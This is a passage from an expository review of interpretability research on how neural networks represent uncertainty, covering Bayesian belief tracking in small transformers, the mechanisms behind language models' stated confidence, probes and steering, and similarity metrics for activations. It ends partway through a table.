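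Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that, in the matching task, the outputs of attention lay along a smooth curve, ordered by how uncertain the network should be. They tested two other kinds of network on the hidden Markov models. Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, did well (an error of 0.024 bits), and an LSTM, an older design, did badly (0.411 bits). A linear readout of the last layer recovered part of the correct uncertainty from Mamba (R² = 0.40) and almost none from the LSTM (R² = 0.004), so the internal readings agreed with the behaviour. But Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether pushing activations along the curve would change the network's uncertainty, so the curve might accompany the calculation without being part of it.

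### One cause and two effects

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) did make changes of this kind in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. Their data come in groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stands for a cause and the other two for its effects, like a disease and two symptoms. Each is either "+" or "−". The cause is "+" half the time, and each effect independently matches it with probability *p*. There are three such families, each with its own six symbols, and their values of *p* are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

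In one of the three families, the network was never trained to predict the cause after seeing both effects, so in the test it had to apply what it had learned from the other two. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 networks, 15 for each choice of held-out family. Each network had only 4,051 adjustable numbers, few enough to trace the whole calculation.

On the log-odds scale, where independent evidence adds up, one effect should move the belief about the cause by log(*p*/(1−*p*)). With natural logarithms and *p* = 0.8, this is log 4, or 1.39. Two effects that agree should move it by 2.77, and two that disagree should cancel out. A single direction in the activations just after attention follows the belief, but only in part:

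| Effects seen (*p* = 0.8) | Correct log-odds that the cause is "+" | Correct probability | Belief direction after attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 1.39 | 80% | +1 |
| + + | 2.77 | 94% | +1 |
| + − | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| − | −1.39 | 20% | −1 |
| − − | −2.77 | 6% | −1 |

The last column shows which way the evidence points but not how much of it there is, because attention in these networks roughly averages the symbols so far, and the average of +1 and +1 is still +1. Yet the networks' final answers were more confident after two agreeing effects than after one, and in the families with full training their log-odds were about right.

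The missing amount comes from layer normalisation, the last step before the output, which in effect divides the activation by its own length. Besides the belief, the activation encodes which of the three variables have appeared. The networks represent these variables roughly as three arrows of equal length, spaced evenly around a circle, so the average of any two is half as long as one arrow. When a second effect appears, the part of the activation that encodes the variables therefore shrinks, while the belief part stays the same.

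Suppose the belief part has length 1 and the other part has length 4. The whole activation then has length √(1 + 16), or 4.12. After a second, agreeing effect, the belief part still has length 1 but the other part has length 2, so the whole has length √(1 + 4), or 2.24. Dividing by the length turns the belief into 0.24 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so it nearly doubles, as it should. These lengths are invented, but Mohammadpour and Franke found this mechanism.

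### Changing the belief by hand

Mohammadpour and Franke then added multiples of the belief direction to the activations just after attention, without changing the symbols the network had seen. A network that has seen one effect must predict both the cause and the other effect (the sibling), and its probability for the sibling should depend on its belief about the cause. If the direction carries that belief, the intervention should change both predictions.

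Let *q* be the probability that the cause is "+". The sibling is "+" with probability *qp* + (1−*q*)(1−*p*). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2*p*−1)(2*q*−1). The function tanh, applied to half the log-odds, also gives twice the probability minus 1. So the two sets of log-odds should satisfy

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{sibling}}{2}\right) = (2p-1)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{parent}}{2}\right),$$

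where "parent" is the cause. When *p* = 0.8 and the network has seen one "+", the cause should have a probability of 80% and the sibling 68%. If a push along the belief direction raises the cause to 94%, the sibling should rise to 76%. However hard the push, the sibling should never exceed 80%, because even a cause that is certainly "+" produces a "+" effect only 80% of the time.

The sibling's probability stayed close to this relation across the range of pushes, most closely in the family with *p* = 0.9. The same push also moved the belief about the cause further after two observed effects than after one, by about the factor the normalisation predicts.

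This is stronger evidence than a probe could give. A probe might predict the cause well just by detecting which symbols have appeared, since the symbols are evidence about the cause. The intervention doesn't change the symbols, so they can't explain its effect. It also distinguishes a belief from a direction that only makes the network more likely to output the cause's "+" symbol, because pushing along such a direction would change the prediction for the cause but not for the sibling.

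The networks had often seen the cause as a symbol in training, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can form a belief about something it never observes. The data also can't establish that the cause produced both effects, because a chain in which one effect produced it and it then produced the other could give exactly the same statistics.

The networks also did worse in the held-out family. Their log-odds were about right after one effect but fell short of the correct value after two that agreed, so the networks were underconfident. The activation shrank too little, with its squared length falling only 67% as much as in the other families. In the invented example, the squared length would fall from 17 to 9 instead of 5, and the belief would grow by a factor of 1.37 instead of 1.84. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to many small misalignments between the network's components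 rather than to any single component. The rule the networks had learned carried over to a new case in direction but only partly in amount, and a test that checked only the most likely cause would have missed the shortfall.

### What a single probe would have missed

These networks respond to how much evidence they have, but an inspector who tested them with a linear probe just after attention could easily have missed this. The probe would have found the same belief after one effect as after two.

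The linear probe fails because the network stores the number of effects separately from the direction of the evidence. The activations after attention do encode how many effects have appeared, but getting the right log-odds requires multiplying that number by the direction, and a linear probe can only add. A more flexible probe could do the multiplication, but it would also find the right log-odds in a network that never combined the two, so it could wrongly suggest that the network had computed them.

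Probes can be similarly misleading in the other small networks. In Piotrowski and colleagues' transformer, a probe placed after attention would suggest that the network becomes overconfident after a long run of the same symbol, though the MLP later corrects this. In Shai and colleagues' three-bit process, a probe of any one layer would miss beliefs that are spread over several. If a probed belief seems not to follow the evidence, an inspector should check whether the output has the same fault. If it doesn't, a later layer probably supplies what the probe missed.

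### Looking for beliefs in language models

Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results do not transfer directly to large models. A trick that relies on counting to two may have no counterpart in a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Shai and colleagues also note that the full set of beliefs for natural language would need more dimensions than the activations have. A model would therefore have to compress those beliefs, and nobody knows which parts it would keep.

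One way around the lack of a correct answer is to give a language model an artificial task. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the curve's true mean and spread. The model's activations lay on smooth, curved surfaces, arranged by mean and spread.

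The curvature affects interventions. When Sarfati and colleagues pushed activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700, the predicted mean passed through 500, as intended, but the predicted spread became far too wide, an error that checking only the mean would have missed. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to its proper value.

They also changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. An ideal observer who assumed that the mean never changes would average all the numbers, and after 300 new ones would expect a mean of 392 and a spread of 196. The model's mean moved to 700 almost at once, while its spread widened at first and settled back to 100 after roughly 300 steps. By that observer's standard, the model wrongly discounted the earlier numbers. But an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also have switched quickly, and most people would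 call that the better response. So even with artificial data, the judgment of a large model can depend on what the tester thinks it should have assumed. The small networks avoid this problem because their training data come from the same process as the test data.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for a structure that small and large models might share by first training small transformers on rolls of loaded dice, where each sequence comes from one die in a fixed set. The activations contain a direction for each die, and the network mixes these directions in proportion to how probable each die is. If the rolls so far make one die 80% likely and another 20%, the activation is about 80% of one direction and 20% of the other. For dice outside the training set, the networks relied on a different, nearly perpendicular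 part of the activations. Yan and colleagues report related structure in 12 pretrained language models. In one of these, the mixture changed much as a Bayesian's probabilities would as evidence built up about which persona the model should adopt. But the method broke down on sequences with scattered brackets, where no short summary of the past is enough. Ordinary language has plenty of similar long-range structure.

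The most direct search in ordinary text so far gave weaker results. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) took 16,384 SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and grouped those that pointed in related directions. He looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and chose 13 for closer study. For comparison, he also grouped features at random, and three of the random groups passed the same initial screening.

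A triangle alone proves little, because separate features could each cover one region of it without encoding any mixture of possibilities. Levinson therefore tested whether the position in the triangle predicted the model's next word better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 real groups passed at least one version of the test, and none of the three random groups did. With so few random groups, this difference could be chance. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would fall among the real ones about 29% of the time.

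Only one group also did well when Levinson steered the model. Its corners seemed to stand for text in the first, second and third person. Steering towards a corner scored an average of 0.419 for producing matching text, compared with up to 0.358 for the random groups. But the second-person corner was barely recognisable, and near the middle of the triangle, where a mixture of possibilities should matter most, the position predicted less than the best single feature did. There is also no correct belief to compare these results with, because nobody can say what probability a model should give to "this text is in the first person" halfway through a sentence.

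As a remedy, Levinson proposes building datasets of text in which the correct belief is known. The previous section's prompts about invented proteins and numbered reports already come close, because they state every probability. An inspector could look for a belief inside a large model as it works through such a prompt, change that belief, and check whether every prediction that depends on it moves by the right amount. Even if the test succeeded, it would cover only cases in which someone had stated the probabilities.

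## What does a language model's stated confidence report?

Nobody can say exactly how confident a language model ought to be about most questions, but anyone with an answer key can check whether it was right. Most research on confidence in large models therefore looks for quantities that predict correct answers. Four are in common use, and they can disagree about the same answer. Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*, and it replies "George Eliot":

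| Quantity | How researchers obtain it | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probability the model gave to the words, or tokens, of its answer | 55% |
| Agreement across samples | Ask the question ten times and count the answers with the same meaning | 9 out of 10 |
| Verbal confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | 95% |
| Internal signal | Train a probe to predict from activations whether answers are right | 80% |

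The token probability is low here because the model might also have written "Mary Ann Evans", the author's real name, which has another 35% of the probability. Agreement avoids this problem by counting both names as the same answer, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Neither agreement nor token probability predicted right answers much better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.54. On ordinary trivia, both scored about 0.83 for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B.

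A model's stated confidence can be a worse guide to correctness than its token probabilities or a probe on its activations. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 TriviaQA questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The model stated close to full confidence in 97.7% of its answers and was right 57.2% of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a score computed from its token probabilities and 0.837 for the best of six probes. The activations therefore held information about correctness that was missing from the stated confidence.

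### From the answer to the number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, produces its stated confidence. They showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without explaining the rating. The answers were right 77.4% of the time, and the ratings tracked their correctness moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12.

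The prompt ends with a colon, after which the model writes its rating. One possibility is that the model works out its confidence there, by looking back at the question and the answer. Another is that it has already done so just after the answer and only retrieves the result at the colon. The line break after the answer makes it possible to tell these apart. Attention in these models only looks backwards, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If they already determine the rating, the model formed its confidence before anyone asked for it. (The prompt does open by announcing a question and an earlier answer, which may hint that some judgment will follow.)

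Kumaran and colleagues first used steering: they found directions that separate high-confidence from low-confidence cases, and pushed the activations along them at one position and layer at a time. Pushing at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Pushing at the final colon had the strongest effect in later layers, 30 to 35, as one would expect if information about confidence moves from the line break to the colon.

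They also steered at three control positions: the token right after the line break, an earlier colon in the instructions, and the colon just before the answer. Steering at these positions had no effect. Without these controls, the result could have meant only that strong enough steering at any position disturbs the model. The token after the line break is the most informative control because it comes after the same question and answer and can draw on the same information.

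Steering shows that the line break *can* change the rating, but not that its natural activation does so. To test this, the researchers used patching on high-confidence cases. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average from 100 other cases, which removed all information about the particular answer, and the rating fell to the lowest step. They then restored single activations from the original run. Restoring the final colon's activation in late layers recovered almost the whole rating, as expected, because the output comes directly from there. Restoring the line break's activation recovered part of the rating, most of all at layer 25. Restoring the activation of the token after the line break had almost no effect.

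The recovery at the line break is only partial because the repair covers one position in one layer. The damaged answer still feeds into every other position, and into later layers at the line break, so the final colon receives a mixture of good and bad information. Kumaran and colleagues add that the stored confidence may be only one of several sources of the rating.

The reverse test, called noising, left the answer intact and replaced one activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. This partly disrupted the rating at the line break and at the final colon, but had no effect at the token after the line break. Again, the remaining layers and positions could make up for some of the loss.

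Swapping activations between questions gave evidence against a simpler explanation of all these results, in which the line break holds a copy of the answer and later layers judge it. The researchers took the line-break activation from one question (the donor) and transplanted it into a run on another (the recipient). Low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence answers, and high-confidence donors raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. These shifts were larger than those from donors whose confidence matched the recipient's, and they peaked at layer 26. The question and answer in the recipient's prompt had not changed, so the transplant must have carried information about confidence that applies across questions.

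Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions to see which way the information travels. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking a control token did, so the colon doesn't seem to work out the confidence from scratch. Stopping it from attending to the line break also had no effect, perhaps because the more than 100 tokens of instructions between the two could relay the information. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, peaking in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28.

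The order of those layers, from answer to line break to colon, fits the account well. But each block left roughly four in five ratings unchanged, so the line break can't be the only route.

The main pattern held for Gemma on mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In Magistral, however, adding noise at the line break had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning contained more copies of the confidence.

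### More than token probability

Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the stored signal contains more than the model's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in confidence ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The control at the colon just before the answer also suggests that the signal contains more, because changing the activation that produces the answer's first token did not change the rating. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that generated the answer.

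The experiment gives better evidence that the stated rating is separate from token probability than that it evaluates the answer. The 38% measures variation in the stated rating rather than in correctness, so it would include a habit of rating history answers higher than chemistry answers for no good reason. Token probability predicted correct answers slightly better than the stated rating did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The 38% also comes from layer 40, well above the layers where changes at the line break most affected the rating. Probes could decode both confidence and correctness even at control positions where interventions had no effect, so a good readout at layer 40 doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe found there.

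### Why the stated number goes wrong

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models hold good information about their own accuracy but still state inaccurate confidence. For each question, they counted how often a model got it right in 50 attempts, and trained a probe to predict this from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, both probes worked on new questions (R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence), but their directions were almost perpendicular. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

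In a toy layer of two numbers, the first might encode accuracy and the second stated confidence. Training could then raise the second number without changing the first, making the model overconfident even though the first number still encoded its accuracy. Even though the two directions are perpendicular, the numbers could still rise and fall together from question to question. The result also depends on how one finds the directions. When Miao and Ungar used the difference between average activations instead of a probe's weights, the similarity reached 0.26.

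When the prompt asked the model both to rate itself and to solve the problem, this second measure fell to −0.63, meaning that the direction of higher stated confidence pointed towards lower accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". However, the experiment does not show that reasoning caused the drop, because the prompt asked for the rating first and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning.

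They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number. For each question, they took the probe's estimate and steered the model along the confidence direction by the amount that would, on average, make it state that figure. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The correction in effect makes the model state the probe's estimate, which someone with access to the activations could print directly. But it does show that the activations contained the information needed for a better estimate, and that the confidence direction controls the stated number. Steering alone could move Llama's average stated confidence on these problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

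In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a language model that raise its stated confidence. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have about 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the raw scores the model gave to high numbers and to low ones. They then collected wrong answers for which this gap shrank when they replaced the model's answer with the true one, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the change.

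A small circuit produced most of the preference for high numbers. Keeping only the top 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections preserved at least 70% of the effect, and cutting those 3,000 removed 74% to 79% of it. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

A control experiment on Qwen changes how one should read this circuit. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect", when the truth is "politician". Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement and measured the average change over many such questions:

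| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The true answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was true, false or absurd. In these cases, the circuit responds to whether the answer is the model's own and hardly at all to whether it is right. This is partly because the researchers kept only cases in which the true answer lowered confidence. In cases where the true answer raised confidence, they found a circuit with none of the same top ten components. So the models are somewhat sensitive to the truth, but that sensitivity seems to depend on different components.

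Steering the ten most important components away from overconfidence improved calibration everywhere. The table below also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% gives a score of 0.25. PopQA contains questions about people and things of varying fame, and NQOpen contains real Google searches.

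| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

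Even after the repair, Qwen's confidence on MMLU was less useful than saying 50% for every answer. For Llama on PopQA, slightly weaker steering gave a higher calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The final increase in steering strength therefore brought average confidence closer to accuracy but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, an ordinary statistical correction that adjusts the stated numbers using a simple curve fitted to questions with known answers, beat the steering in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues made. They present the steering mainly as evidence that they found the right components, and it serves that purpose better than it corrects the model's confidence.

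Cacioli tried to train the fault out of Gemma 3 4B. The preregistered plan was to draw ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, count how many were right, and teach the model to state a matching confidence, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. The plan included a filter that kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. The training instead lowered the AUROC of the stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

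The filter caused this failure by removing almost every question with a low target, so the model learned to give 95% regardless of the question. When Cacioli dropped the filter, the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. This version wasn't part of the registered plan, so the result needs repeating. It also had drawbacks. Accuracy was again about 50%, and the model almost always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%, although it was right 22% of the time when it gave 5% and 77% of the time when it gave 95%. On MMLU, which the training hadn't covered, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

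### Where the correctness signal sits

If the model's stated confidence is unreliable, we might read the internal signal directly instead. We would then need to know what the signal depends on and whether it works on new kinds of questions.

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *SCIURus* whether a probe's confidence comes from the same parts of a network as the answer. They trained probes on eight models to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer it correctly. Then they blanked out the subject of a question, such as the name in "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", and restored activations one location at a time. Locations that brought back the right answer mostly brought back the probe's confidence too, and in most cases the effect on one predicted the effect on the other well (R² above 0.6). Switching off whole components gave a weaker match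 (median R² of 0.33), but it still beat chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set.

Some overlap is inevitable, because the probe reads the network's last layer and anything that wrecks the computation will affect both. But when Zhao and colleagues compared their overconfidence circuit with the circuit that retrieves the answer, only about three of the top ten components were the same. The probe's signal seems to come from the process of answering, while much of the stated number seems to come from somewhere else.

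To examine what the signal looks like, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, gave 11 models right and wrong answers to the same TruthfulQA questions and recorded the activations at the end of each answer. Probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. A much simpler method did about as well. It averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong answers separately, then assigned each new answer to the nearer average. This method needed only two to eight dimensions of an activation space that has hundreds or thousands. Steering Qwen2-7B along the direction that separates right from wrong answers changed how often it answered wrongly, from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, so the signal has some influence on what the model says.

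Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on other questions. They averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, and scored 0.18 to 0.47 on a fourth, HaluEval, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA probe's. Training on several sets at once and testing on a set left out of training raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models.

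Cho and colleagues interpret this as one kind of signal that points in different directions for different data. A less favorable interpretation is that each probe learned whatever separates right from wrong answers in its own set, such as the sound of a popular myth, and that training on several sets removes some of these cues. The internal signal had an advantage only on misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true and using the probability of "true" gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for the activations.

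A signal tied to a known computation should transfer better, as it did when Huang and colleagues changed the currency in their questions about prices. To decide whether a price lies between two bounds, a model has to compute whether it is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. Huang and colleagues had located the activations that carry these two results. For each new question, they transplanted those activations into runs on other questions that the model had answered correctly. If the outputs changed to match the new answer regardless of which question received the activations, the model had probably solved the new question by its usual sound method, so they predicted that its answer was right. Over five tasks, this raised the average AUROC by 13.84% compared with earlier methods. However, the method requires knowing how the model does the task, which nobody has worked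 out for most tasks.

### How hard is it to change the answer?

In October 2026, Komanduri and colleagues proposed a measure that needs neither an answer key nor a known mechanism. They steer a model increasingly strongly until its answer changes, reasoning that an answer with firm support inside the network should take stronger steering to change.

Steering needs a direction, and they obtain one with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word the model can produce, this tool estimates the direction in which a small push makes the model more likely to say that word later on. Just before the model answers, Komanduri and colleagues use the lens to find the word that comes out on top in most of the last ten layers. They then push the activations towards and away from that word in small steps. If *h* is an activation and *v* is the word's direction, scaled to length 1, their measure is

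$$\alpha^{*} = \min |\alpha| \quad \text{such that replacing } h \text{ with } h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,v \text{ changes the answer.}$$

An α* of 0.05 means that a push 5% as long as the activation was enough.

On TriviaQA, it took an average push of 0.151 to change Llama-3.1-8B's right answers and 0.047 to change its wrong ones. Over all models and question sets, the AUROC of this measure, α*, ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, which is respectable for a score computed without an answer key. Token probability doesn't need an answer key either, and it did better for Llama on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.74 for α*. α* can be more useful in combination with other scores. Adding it to agreement across samples raised the AUROC for Gemma-3-12B on TriviaQA from 0.653 to 0.752, but adding it to token probability on medical exam questions made the predictions slightly worse in all three models.

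A model can also hold a wrong answer firmly. Changing Llama's wrong answers on TruthfulQA took an average push of 0.137, almost as much as changing its right answers on TriviaQA.

Komanduri and colleagues tried to show that learning a fact makes the answer sturdier. They trained models on Wikipedia material about certain people and things, then compared the change in α* for these subjects with the change for control subjects left out of the training. In Llama, α* rose from 0.042 to 0.060 for the trained subjects and fell from 0.043 to 0.037 for the controls, as predicted. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by 0.018 for the trained subjects but also by 0.016 for the controls, even though the model had learned almost nothing new about them. Most of Qwen's gain therefore came from something other than learning the facts.

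### Familiarity or evidence

All these signals are judged by how well they predict right answers, and a signal can predict them well without responding to evidence. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about famous people right and 50% of those about obscure people, with equal numbers of each. As with the two groups of patients in the first section, a signal that depends only on whether the name is famous could be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.74. Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence (0.71) and token probability (0.75) had similar AUROCs.

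Some of the probes could be doing little more than this. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe and Teplica and colleagues' probes both take their reading before the model has answered, so they can only measure how well the model tends to do on that sort of question. In one example, Teplica and colleagues blanked out the name in "What is the owner of Google Street View?" and then restored the token "Google". The probe's confidence went up, while the probability of the right answer, which is also "Google", went down. They saw the same pattern in many questions that contained their own answer. The model may have a mechanism that avoids copying words from the question, but a probe that responds to a recognisable name would also behave this way.

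For trivia, familiarity with the topic is a sensible guide to how confident a model should be, because a model usually remembers more about famous people. It becomes dangerous when the answer depends on evidence in the prompt. A collapsed lung is a familiar topic whether the shadow on the X-ray is clear or faint, so confidence based on familiarity would be high in both cases.

To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to vary the evidence while keeping the question and answer the same, and separately vary the familiarity. For example, the researcher could write a prompt in which a parcel is equally likely to have gone to the north or the south depot, and a witness with a known record of accuracy saw where it went. The prompt would then give the answer "north", and the researcher would read the signal at the line break after it.

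| The witness says | How often the witness is right | Correct probability of "north" |
|---|---|---|
| North | 60% | 60% |
| North | 90% | 90% |
| South | 60% | 40% |
| South | 90% | 10% |

Each version would run twice, once with the parcel addressed to Marie Curie and once to an invented person. The name has no bearing on the depot, so a signal that tracks the evidence should give the four values in the table both times. A signal of familiarity would be higher for Curie and would not depend on the witness. The last two rows test for a third possibility, a signal that rises whenever the prompt contains a high number such as 90%.

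Existing experiments supply parts of this test. Cho and colleagues compare two answers to the same question, so familiarity with the topic can't explain their result, but they vary the answer rather than the evidence. Huang and colleagues check whether a model used the facts in the prompt, but in their tasks those facts fully determine the answer, so there are no degrees of support to track. Komanduri and colleagues cite work by Brzezinka (2026) on a related problem, separating familiarity with a subject from factual reliability. Behavioural tests have shown that stronger evidence can raise a model's stated confidence, but they don't show where in the network this happens.

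A researcher could complete the design with Kumaran and colleagues' swaps, transplanting the line-break activation from the run with the 90% witness into the run with the 60% witness while keeping the name the same. If the stored signal reflects the evidence, the stated confidence should rise from about 60% to about 90%, and so should anything else that depends on the signal, such as the odds the model would accept on a bet about the parcel. Swapping the activation between the Marie Curie and invented-person runs, with the same witness, should not change the stated confidence or the odds.

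## Do similar inputs produce similar internal representations?

Before researchers can check whether a network represents similar inputs similarly, they have to decide which differences matter for the task, because any two inputs are alike in some ways and different in others. Two X-rays may be alike because they share the noise of the same scanner or because they both show a collapsed lung. "The lung has collapsed" and "The lung has not collapsed" differ by one word but mean opposite things, while "The patient has a pneumothorax" shares few words with the first sentence but means much the same.

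Suppose *d*(*x*, *x*′) measures how much two inputs differ in ways that matter, and *h*(*x*) is the network's activation for the input *x*. A sound representation should then satisfy

$$a\,d(x,x') \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; b\,d(x,x')$$

for some fixed positive numbers *a* and *b*, where the middle term is the ordinary distance between the two activations. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, for example, inputs that differ by 1 must have activations between 2 and 5 apart.

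The left-hand inequality fails when a network merges inputs that differ in a relevant way, such as a healthy lung and a collapsed one. The right-hand inequality fails when a network is unstable, so that a trivial change to the input changes the activation a lot. Mathematicians call the two inequalities together the bi-Lipschitz condition. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses this condition to explain why networks can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. The paper notes that for sentences, *d* should measure the difference in meaning rather than the number of changed words or letters.

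The condition is too strict about irrelevant variation. If two X-rays differ only in scanner noise, *d* is zero and the activations have to be identical, even though a difference between them does no harm if no later layer depends on it. A practical test would therefore allow some tolerance, or measure distance only along directions that affect the output. It would also need a substitute for *d*, since nobody has a formula for differences in meaning. Researchers mostly use pairs of inputs whose relation they already know, such as a sentence and its paraphrase.

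### Scores for comparing activations

The most common score for two activations **u** and **v** is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose that paraphrases have an average cosine of 0.90 in some layer. This sounds like good evidence that the layer encodes meaning, but if unrelated sentences average 0.85, most of the score comes from something that all sentences share.

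A cosine of 0.90 between two paraphrases can reflect only weak similarity between the parts of their activations that vary from sentence to sentence. For example, if every activation has a shared part of length 2.38 and, at right angles to it, an individual part of length 1, two sentences with unrelated individual parts have a cosine of 2.38²/(2.38² + 1), or 0.85. Two paraphrases then reach 0.90 if their individual parts have a cosine of only 0.33.

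The averages also don't show how much the scores vary. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.01, a pair of paraphrases almost always scores higher than an unrelated pair. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the paraphrases score higher only about 76% of the time.

The problem can be far worse in real language models than in this example. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 networks that turn sentences into lists of numbers. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. One of the 768 numbers in each list accounted for 41% of the variation between sentences. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) had already traced the problem to a few such "rogue" dimensions, which dominate the cosine of any two words.

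One remedy is to subtract the average similarity score of random pairs. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a layer where two random words score 0.99 on average. If the same word in two different contexts scores 0.95 in that layer, its two representations are less alike than those of two random words usually are.

Another remedy is to remove the dominant directions. Parupudi removed the ten strongest from each of the nine networks where a few directions held much of the variation, and the correlation between cosine scores and the reference labels for the sentence pairs rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten networks, where the variation was more evenly spread, removing the strongest directions made the scores slightly worse because those directions carried real information. Parupudi concludes that cosine works well for most networks trained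 specifically to compare sentences, but is risky when applied to the raw activations of an ordinary language model.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares many pairs at once. A researcher measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates these distances with another set of distances for the same pairs:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}_{\,i<j}\bigl(D_{ij},\,D'_{ij}\bigr).$$

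The second set can come from another network, from people's ratings of how alike the inputs are, or from a property that matters to the task. For example, suppose X-rays A and B show collapsed lungs, while C and D show healthy ones. A and C come from one scanner, and B and D come from another.

| Pair | Difference in condition | Difference in scanner | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
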